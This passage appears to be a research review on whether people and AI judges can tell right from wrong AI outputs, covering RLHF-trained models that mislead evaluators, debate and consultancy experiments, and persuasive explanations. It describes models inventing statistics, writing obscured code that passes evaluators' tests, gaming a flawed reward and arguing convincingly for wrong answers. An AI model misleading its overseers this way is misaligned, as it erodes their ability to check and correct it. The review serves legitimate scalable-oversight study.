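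The researchers then gave new participants about five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. These participants scored 48%, which was indistinguishable from guessing. The training seems to have removed the reversal, but it didn't enable ordinary people to tell the faces apart. People with exceptional face recognition skills scored 54% without training and 64% with it.

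Other recent studies found no reversal. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on images from five generators. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on faces from Adobe Firefly. The table compares accuracy before any extended training. The figure for Miller and colleagues is balanced accuracy, and a dash marks a format with no comparable percentage.

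| Image generator | Study | One face at a time | Real and AI faces side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Miller and colleagues | 43% | – |
| StyleGAN2 | Guo and colleagues | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | Gray and colleagues | – | 42% |
| StyleGAN3 | Guo and colleagues | 65% | 67% |
| Adobe Firefly | Ivory and colleagues | 65% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Guo and colleagues | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | Guo and colleagues | 78% | 85% |

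The choice of images could plausibly explain the most striking difference, which is between the two side-by-side results for StyleGAN3 (42% and 67%). Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats, glasses or hands in front of them. Guo and colleagues examined images straight from the generators and found that more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with glasses had mismatched frames or lenses, so leaving out glasses would remove one of the best cues. The AI faces that Miller and colleagues used also had no obvious flaws, because researchers had screened them. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and Guo and colleagues used only 30 AI images per generator in their main study, so some of the difference may come from the particular faces.

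Images from the newer generators were not harder to spot. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the overly polished, idealised look of Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 images, which untrained people notice easily. Ivory and colleagues found that Firefly faces seemed slightly more distinctive than real ones, whereas StyleGAN2 faces had seemed less distinctive. The same cue can therefore lead people to the right answer for one generator and the wrong answer for another.

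Selecting difficult examples does not always push human accuracy below chance. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, assembled a deliberately difficult set of real pictures and Midjourney images, and 165 people still classified 54% of them correctly.

### Why judging the source is not judging correctness

The studies of texts and faces show that cues can reverse, but their percentages do not apply to oversight. An overseer usually knows that an AI system produced the output and has to decide whether it is right. The same system can give right and wrong answers in the same style. A grammatical mistake may be evidence about who wrote a sentence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the sentence is true.

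An overseer can also often check the output, whereas someone looking at a portrait has little evidence besides the picture. A failed test is a highly valid cue that the output is wrong, and a system cannot remove that cue just by rewording the output.

The systems also differ in what developers trained them to do. Training a face generator rewards images that resemble real photographs, which is directly the quality participants have to judge. People's approval of an answer, by contrast, depends partly on whether it is right, especially when they can check. The parallel with oversight is therefore closest when overseers have little time or expertise and have to rely on how an answer reads.

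### Persuasive language is a poor warning sign

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judgments of correctness made by AI models rather than people. Fourteen models that can process images judged 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges always saw the picture. They saw each answer on its own, with a plain justification, with step-by-step reasoning, and with arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques.

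| Material with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations led the judges to approve more of both the right and the wrong answers, but did not make wrong answers look better than right ones. On average, *c* fell by about 0.4, meaning the judges became more lenient, while *d′*, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, did not clearly change.

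The example with drafts would suggest this, because right and wrong answers both came with explanations. The averages in the table also suggest roughly what would happen if only the wrong answers came with a plain justification. The judges would approve about 77% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and *d′* would be about 0.20, compared with 0.54 when no answer has an explanation. They would lose most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but would stay above chance.

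Three language models rated how persuasive the language of each argument was. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments lowered rejections of wrong answers. Threats received the highest ratings and dense information the lowest, but they lowered rejections by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 percentage points.

Whether the explanation supported the particular answer mattered more. Generic text that did not address the question made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning from a different question made them much stricter. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments reduced the share of deliberately wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

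The average ratings of the techniques ranged from only about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so Cai and colleagues cannot rule out a larger effect from much more forceful language. But plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers just as much as pushy or emotional language did, and a reviewer who looked only for such language would miss them.

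## Did training on human approval push evaluators below chance?

Training on human approval can work like the AI system in the previous section that writes ten drafts and shows the most convincing one. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this by asking people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In all three set-ups, people made more mistakes when judging the outputs from after RLHF, and in one they were wrong more often than right.

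### Two tasks and three rewards

The passages in the question-answering task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For this task, Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from earlier research on debate. For the programming task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the reference solutions to APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the APPS tests, about 34 per problem.

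They then trained these models with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards. For question answering, the task-specific reward came from a model that predicted whether people would accept an argument for an answer. The general reward came from a model that predicted which of two chatbot replies people prefer. It had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two AI models.

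For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on a pilot study in which people ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS received the reward. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

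### The evaluators

The researchers drew 250 questions for each task and had evaluators judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. They hired 45 freelancers for the question-answering task and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For programming, they hired 20 and kept 10, dropping those who cheated or were careless. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters.

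Evaluators had three minutes for each question. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so evaluators could only search it for relevant parts. They did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Less effort does not seem to explain the extra mistakes after RLHF. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both question-answering models. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on post-RLHF outputs than on pre-RLHF ones (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

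The confidence ratings are less useful than the verdicts. In the programming task, evaluators who claimed 100% confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for an incorrect one. Those who claimed 75% earned $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for an incorrect one. Claiming full confidence therefore paid best for any verdict that seemed more likely right than wrong. For example, an evaluator who thought a verdict had a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 for claiming 100% confidence and $3.20 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

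### What happened to the error rates

The table shows the share of all verdicts that were mistaken and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Set-up | Mistaken verdicts before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
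| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming. Correctness hardly improved, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. A developer relying on these evaluators would have concluded that the models had improved.

Evaluators' accuracy fell below 50% only with the task-specific reward, dropping from 57.1% to 41.5%. In programming, it fell by almost as much (14.4 points, compared with 15.6), but from a higher starting point, 68.7% to 54.3%. Whether evaluators ended up below chance therefore depended partly on how accurate they were before RLHF.

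In question answering, using each question's most popular wrong answer probably lowered evaluators' starting accuracy. This cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because evaluators judged both models on the same questions. But with easier questions, the same fall might have left them above 50%.

### Reconstructing *d′*

To calculate *d′* as defined earlier, we need the true approval rate *T*, which Wen and colleagues do not report. It can be worked out from the error rate, the false approval rate *F* and the share *b* of outputs that were correct:

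*T* = 1 − [error rate − (1 − *b*)*F*] / *b*

The values of *b* come from a critique of the study by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They put the question-answering model's accuracy at about 52% before RLHF with the general reward and about 50% after. They measured 35% for the programming model before RLHF and describe this as similar to the original result. The reconstruction below assumes that half of the answers and 35% of the programs were correct, both before and after RLHF.

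| Set-up | *T* before | *T* after | *d′* before | *d′* after | *c* before | *c* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 55% | 48% | +0.36 | −0.44 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Question answering, general reward | 65% | 74% | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.15 | −0.58 |
| Programming | 66% | 58% | +0.94 | +0.26 | +0.07 | −0.08 |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators had the same approval rates as the rater in Case B, so they approved wrong answers more often than right ones. With the general reward, they lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and became more lenient. In programming, they still approved correct outputs more often than incorrect ones, but by a much smaller margin than before.

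These numbers are approximate because the published rates come from different sets of questions. The researchers first chose 100 questions that both models had answered correctly and 100 that both had answered incorrectly. They then added 50 that only one model had answered correctly. To estimate the overall error rates, they weighted each kind of question by how common it was. But they calculated the false approval rates only from questions that both models had got wrong.

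This mismatch has less effect on the sign of *d′* than on the lean towards approving. When half of the outputs are correct, *T* − *F* equals 1 minus twice the error rate, whatever the false approval rate. An error rate of 58.5% therefore means that evaluators approved correct answers 17 percentage points less often than wrong ones. With *F* at 65%, *d′* would reach zero only if about 22% of the answers were correct, far below the actual share. The programming estimates also change little if half of the programs were correct, with *d′* falling from about +0.98 to +0.22.

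The estimates of *c* are less certain. With the general reward, the reconstructed rates imply that overall approval rose by 16 points, but the reported rise was 9.4, so the evaluators' leniency probably increased less than the table suggests. The two question-answering set-ups also started from the same model, so the gap between +0.36 and +0.47 roughly shows how much the estimates depend on the questions and their weights.

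### Is 41.5% reliably below chance?

If the 250 verdicts after RLHF with the task-specific reward were independent and counted equally, the standard error for someone guessing would be 3.2 points. An accuracy of 41.5% would then be about 2.7 standard errors below 50%, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred tests, counting both directions. (This assumes one verdict per output, which roughly fits the 150 hours of evaluation that the researchers report.)

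However, the 35 evaluators gave about seven verdicts each on this model's outputs. If the correctness of any two verdicts by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 250 verdicts would be worth about 155 independent ones, by the formula for repeated judgments given earlier. The score would be 2.1 standard errors below chance.

The weights can weaken the evidence further. The 50 questions that only one model answered correctly represent all such questions in the wider set. If these made up half of the wider set, those 50 verdicts would carry half the total weight, and the 250 verdicts would provide as much evidence as about 160 equally weighted ones. With both problems together, they would provide as much as roughly 100. The score would then be only 1.7 standard errors below chance, and someone guessing would score at least that far from 50% about 9% of the time. The score is also the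 lowest of three results.

Wen and colleagues tested whether each evaluator made more mistakes after RLHF than before it, not whether the score was below chance. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward (*p* = 0.003), 76% with the general reward (*p* = 0.003) and 90% in programming (*p* = 0.049).

The *p*-value for the general reward is surprisingly low. If the 250 verdicts on each model were independent, a change at least as large as the 7.4-point rise in mistakes would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test may have used the unweighted verdicts, in which case it does not directly test the 7.4-point rise. The evidence for a rise with the task-specific reward is stronger, because 15.6 points is about 3.5 standard errors under the same assumption.

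The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people judged the model trained with the task-specific reward less accurately, but weaker evidence that they did worse than guessing.

### How wrong outputs won approval

The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. Correct programs already pass simple tests, so rewarding a model for passing two of them mainly changes its incorrect programs. This is close to the one-sided selection described in the previous section. Evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, which became less informative once training had favoured incorrect programs that passed them.

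Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The evaluators' tests were not part of the training, so something the model learned from the two tests in the reward carried over to them.

The programs also became harder to read after RLHF. In one problem, the program had to decide whether parts of a list of 1s and −1s could add up to zero. The program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the evaluator could easily find the mistake in a separate, clearly named function. The one it wrote after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it put everything into loops and conditions and passed every test the evaluator tried. On average, incorrect programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complex control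 flow.

In question answering, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found its inventions more convincing after RLHF. For example, one question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. The earlier version gave a vague explanation. The later one presented long quotations with statistics on the benefits to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated, but the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

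The later model's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the earlier model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which the evaluator noticed. The later model argued for the wrong answer throughout. It also produced arguments that seemed logical but contained a subtle error, and it sometimes picked real but misleading passages from the text.

These examples explain why evaluators would approve more wrong answers, but not why they would score below chance. If the model became equally good at arguing for right and wrong answers, evaluators would approve more of both, and their accuracy would fall towards 50%, as it did with the general reward.

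With the task-specific reward, evaluators seem to have approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Their approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1 points. If half of the answers were wrong, that would add about 12 points to the overall error rate, but the error rate rose by 15.6 points. The rest must come from rejections of correct answers, unless it comes from the mismatch between the two sets of questions. The published examples all concern wrong answers, so they cannot show why correct ones would have become less convincing.

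The examples also don't show whether the model represented its wrong outputs as wrong. Wen and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about its output. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished its misleading outputs, or it may have had one that the probe missed.

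### Rewarding correct outputs instead

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. The question-answering model received this reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for writing a program that passed all of the APPS tests. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

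Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals rose much less than they had with the other rewards. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes errors much more convincing depends on what it rewards.

The comparison is less informative for question answering, because the reward ignored the argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as a rejection. A model that isn't rewarded for arguing well could easily make fewer errors that convince evaluators. The experiment does not show what would happen if training rewarded both a correct answer and a good argument for it. In programming, where the whole output affected the reward, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the results better.

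### Missing stories

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the training with the general reward, hoping to build on it. As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The starting model in the published code also favored one letter, choosing B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to fit a prompt of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened versions. It judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. In most cases, the model being trained could only guess and then write an argument for its guess.

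The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's output. Without the story, they could not check a quotation or reward an answer for matching the text. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story. The human verdicts in those examples came from an earlier study whose judges also lacked the full story but had help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

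Chandna and colleagues then changed how the model was trained with the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing stories had kept it low.

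But they go too far when they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing stories. With the new model and shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the other changes were enough to remove that pattern. They did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the training may still be making arguments more convincing without making answers more correct, which was the original concern.

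The critique has other gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new outputs. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make very convincing mistakes, and only having people judge those mistakes would show whether it did. They also reran only the training with the general reward. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problems, which is reasonable given how its reward model was trained, but they did not test this.

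The flaws were less severe in the programming task. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but would be surprised if it explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

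### The reply

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They described the trained model as a "model organism", meaning an example of a problem that researchers create to study it. They had not instructed the model to deceive people, shown it examples of deception or directly rewarded deception. In their view, a flawed reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional.

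They also defended the set-up as realistic. Popular software for reinforcement learning commonly shortens long texts, and although the leading companies may be able to avoid this, many others cannot. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text.

The first part of the reply is convincing but incomplete. Nobody told the model to mislead people, and its errors misled people who were not involved in the training. But the original paper presented its method as a standard form of RLHF and did not mention that the stories were missing. Readers would not have expected a model to learn reading comprehension without most of the text.

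The comparison with hurried readers is weaker, because a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation or find the relevant paragraph. In the reconstruction, the evaluators had a *d′* of about 0.4 before RLHF, so their approval contained some information about which answers were correct. A reward model that isn't given the story has almost no way to get that information.

### What the human scores still show

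The critique concerns the training. The evaluators had the full passages when they gave their verdicts, so their error rates are still valid measurements of how they judged these outputs. But the stories missing from the training change the likely explanation for those errors. The experiment with the task-specific reward shows what can happen when training favours convincing arguments and has almost no way to favour true ones. It does not show that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

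The programming results are better evidence about training on an imperfect but partly informative reward, because a program that passes two tests is more likely to work. Evaluators there made many more mistakes but stayed above chance. The only score below 50% came from the set-up whose reward model was never given the stories, either while learning to predict approval or while training the answering model. Nobody has repeated that set-up with the full stories and new human evaluators.

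## How well do people judge when an AI argues for a wrong answer?

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model chose which answer to defend. In many other experiments, the researchers tell an adviser which answer to argue for, so they control how often it is wrong. People in these experiments accepted many wrong answers, sometimes most of them. But in every study that reports right and wrong advice separately, they accepted right advice more often than wrong advice. They tended to agree with the adviser, but they were not worse than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

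### One adviser or two

In a consultancy, an adviser argues for one answer, and a judge who knows less decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Researchers use both to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check by themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

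*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge could not score above 50% just by deferring to them. The even split also makes consultancy comparable to debate, which always has one adviser on each side. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time and is not instructed to defend wrong answers.

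In an open consultancy, the adviser picks its own side. This is closer to ordinary use, but it means that a judge who always agrees is right as often as the adviser. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge with 70% accuracy does worse than someone who agrees without reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that the original proposal for open consultancy also involved training the adviser to be convincing, which they left out of their own experiments.

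### Questions about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly experienced student debaters, took turns as judges and advisers. In some sessions, GPT-4 was the adviser instead.

With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were defending a wrong answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest.

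The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily, so judges could often catch it in a lie or get it to make a good case for the other side. When it was honest, judges found no lies but couldn't rule them out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. When consultants are right half the time, 78% accuracy means that judges agreed with right consultants 56 percentage points more often than with wrong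 ones (twice 78, minus 100). Whatever the two agreement rates were, a gap that large means *d′* was at least 1.5.

Judges in both experiments often erred because they failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the misjudged consultancies that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined. In only 14% of Khan and colleagues' cases, the judge went along with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. The consultants mostly quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that would have refuted it. When a consultant says there is no evidence for the other side, the judge cannot tell whether that is true or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote any such evidence.

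Judges were also too confident. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. Immediately answering "50%" every time would have scored −1, while judges of human consultants averaged −1.24. The deductions lowered that average by only about 0.2. The judges' verdicts were right 74% of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more useful than a constant 50% because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

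### What happens when advisers become more persuasive

These models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. How the results change with the adviser's skill is more informative. On average across consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 about 44% of the time and with skilled human debaters about 64%. Judges' accuracy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with the human debaters, a difference that could be due to chance.

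Khan and colleagues tested the trend more systematically, but with AI judges. As they selected consultants' arguments more heavily for persuasiveness, the judges agreed with the consultants more and became less accurate. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve arguments for wrong ones. In debates, they found that arguments for the wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness. This matches the earlier example of choosing the best of ten drafts, where equal selection helps wrong outputs more if they vary more.

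Selection eventually pushed the overseer below chance in that example, but not in this experiment, where AI judges of GPT-4 Turbo's consultancies were still right 54% of the time.

There is less evidence from human judges. In a separate test with 519 human judgments, Khan and colleagues used two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, as advisers. Both were less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo, and judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right. Debate also worked less well with these models. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, the opposite of the result for consultants.

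### Disputed facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject people already disagreed about, whereas judges of an unfamiliar story start with almost no opinion. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who said whether specific claims were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o advisers. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, from 61% to 60%.

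The stable average hides large changes. The published results for 448 consultancies can be regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Judges who agreed before the consultancy | Judges who agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

After hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer, judges answered correctly only 37% of the time. Judges with mainstream views did worse (29%) than sceptics (47%), largely because they more often abandoned a correct answer. Mainstream judges still sided with consultants who were right more often (86%) than with those who were wrong (71%).

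The table also shows why a change in belief is a poor measure of whether wrong advice looks better than right advice. Consultants arguing for wrong answers raised agreement by 24 percentage points and those arguing for right answers raised it by 22, yet judges still agreed with the right consultants far more often. The wrong consultants had more people to persuade because most judges initially disagreed with them.

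In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 participants rated how true 20 statements seemed, read honest or deceptive feedback from GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. The study concluded that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. That is a reason for concern about misinformation, but it doesn't establish that participants scored below chance at telling true statements from false ones. Deceptive feedback could change their ratings more than honest feedback did and still leave them believing more true statements than false ones.

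*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) goes further in controlling what judges believe at the start, so that about half begin with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The 48.8% is the only overall human score under 50% after advice in any of these studies, but it isn't evidence that the judges discriminated worse than chance. It is consistent with 39 right answers out of 80, and someone guessing would do that badly or worse 46% of the time. The 41.3% can't reflect misleading arguments either, because the judges had not yet heard any.

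### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

An AI system can also argue for a wrong answer without being told to. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to judge 200 claims and explain its verdicts. All the claims were written to fool readers, and half were true. ChatGPT judged 78% of them correctly. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, then judged 20 claims each.

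| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Si and colleagues describe the 35% accuracy as below random, which is true of those claims. Comparing it with the 49% people scored without help is more useful, because it shows that the claims ChatGPT got wrong were also somewhat harder for people. The wrong explanations lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points.

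Participants often said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Those who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man had died and been buried, then gave details that confirmed it. Better models may contradict themselves less often, which would make their errors harder to catch this way.

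People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same (74% and 73%). Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time and seems to have lowered accuracy on claims where ChatGPT was wrong.

### An adviser that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied the more ordinary situation in which people know that a model is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and then again after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four.

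People answered correctly 55% of the time alone and 71% after the chat, but copying the model's guess would have scored 75%. When the guess was wrong, they answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). Their overall score of 71% implies that they were correct about 82% of the time when the guess was right.

The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had avoided the model's error. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the right answer, so people no longer had to resist wrong advice. In 40, people had noticed contradictions or worked out the answer from several replies. The rest were mostly slips or luck.

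Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, which is not a reliable difference. In an exploratory analysis by Recchia and colleagues, those who read the arguments were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, apparently without losing accuracy when it was right. This hints that they were better at telling right guesses from wrong ones, but the planned test for such a difference did not find one.

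The second study gave people much more opportunity to catch errors. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave their confidence in each answer, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. It also suggested questions for half of the participants to investigate.

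The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it.

That reasoning can be sound. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should become about 80% confident after finding no contradiction, and drop to about 33% after finding one. Her average confidence in wrong answers should then fall from 75% to about 66%, because the large drops after contradictions outweigh the small rises after fruitless searches. In the study, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants either read too much into fruitless searches or missed what the contradictions meant. Recchia and colleagues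 call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But final accuracy was 74% without the suggested questions and 73% with them. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. GPT-4 and people researching on their own were therefore each right about three-quarters of the time, and combining them did no better, although ten people are too few for a precise comparison.

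In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, AAAI version) reanalysed 399 of the conversations about factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. This pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where participants could not already know the answers.

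Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a four-choice test, and the model is right 60% of the time whether she knows the answer or not. With this strategy she would score 76%, compared with 60% for the model alone and 55% if she guessed whenever she didn't know the answer. But she never evaluates the model's arguments, so she catches none of its errors on the questions she can't answer herself.

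The explanation is plausible, but the number of messages is weak evidence for it. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if talking to the model helps.

### Deferential or misled?

The results above give the values of discrimination and response bias below if agreeing with the adviser counts as approval. For the groups in the fact-checking study that did not see ChatGPT's verdict, approval means giving the same verdict as ChatGPT.

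| Experiment | Right advice approved | Wrong advice approved | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human consultant | 88% | 40% | +1.43 | −0.46 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 consultant | 74% | 13% | +1.77 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 claims, before consultancy | 62% | 39% | +0.58 | −0.01 |
| COVID-19 claims, after consultancy | 84% | 63% | +0.67 | −0.66 |
| Fact-checking, claim only | 61% | 51% | +0.25 | −0.15 |
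| Fact-checking, ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | +0.74 | −0.76 |
| Fact-checking, Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | +0.91 | −0.35 |
| Fact-checking, explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | +0.76 | −0.23 |
| Chat with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 62.5% | +0.60 | −0.62 |

Every *d′* is positive, though these are rough estimates from average rates. In the three rows where people saw the advice and approved most of the wrong advice, they approved right advice more often by at least three standard errors, if the verdicts are treated as independent. The least certain of these is the chat with GPT-3.5, because the chatbot sometimes changed its answer. Even without the 20 cases in which it switched to the right answer, people would have sided with 70% of its wrong guesses, still fewer than the 82% of right ones.

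The COVID-19 study is the clearest case of deference. Hearing a consultant barely changed how well people told right positions from wrong ones, but it lowered their threshold for agreeing by about 0.65. In the fact-checking study, ChatGPT's explanations made people much more willing to agree with it, but also better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The 35% figure reveals only the first effect.

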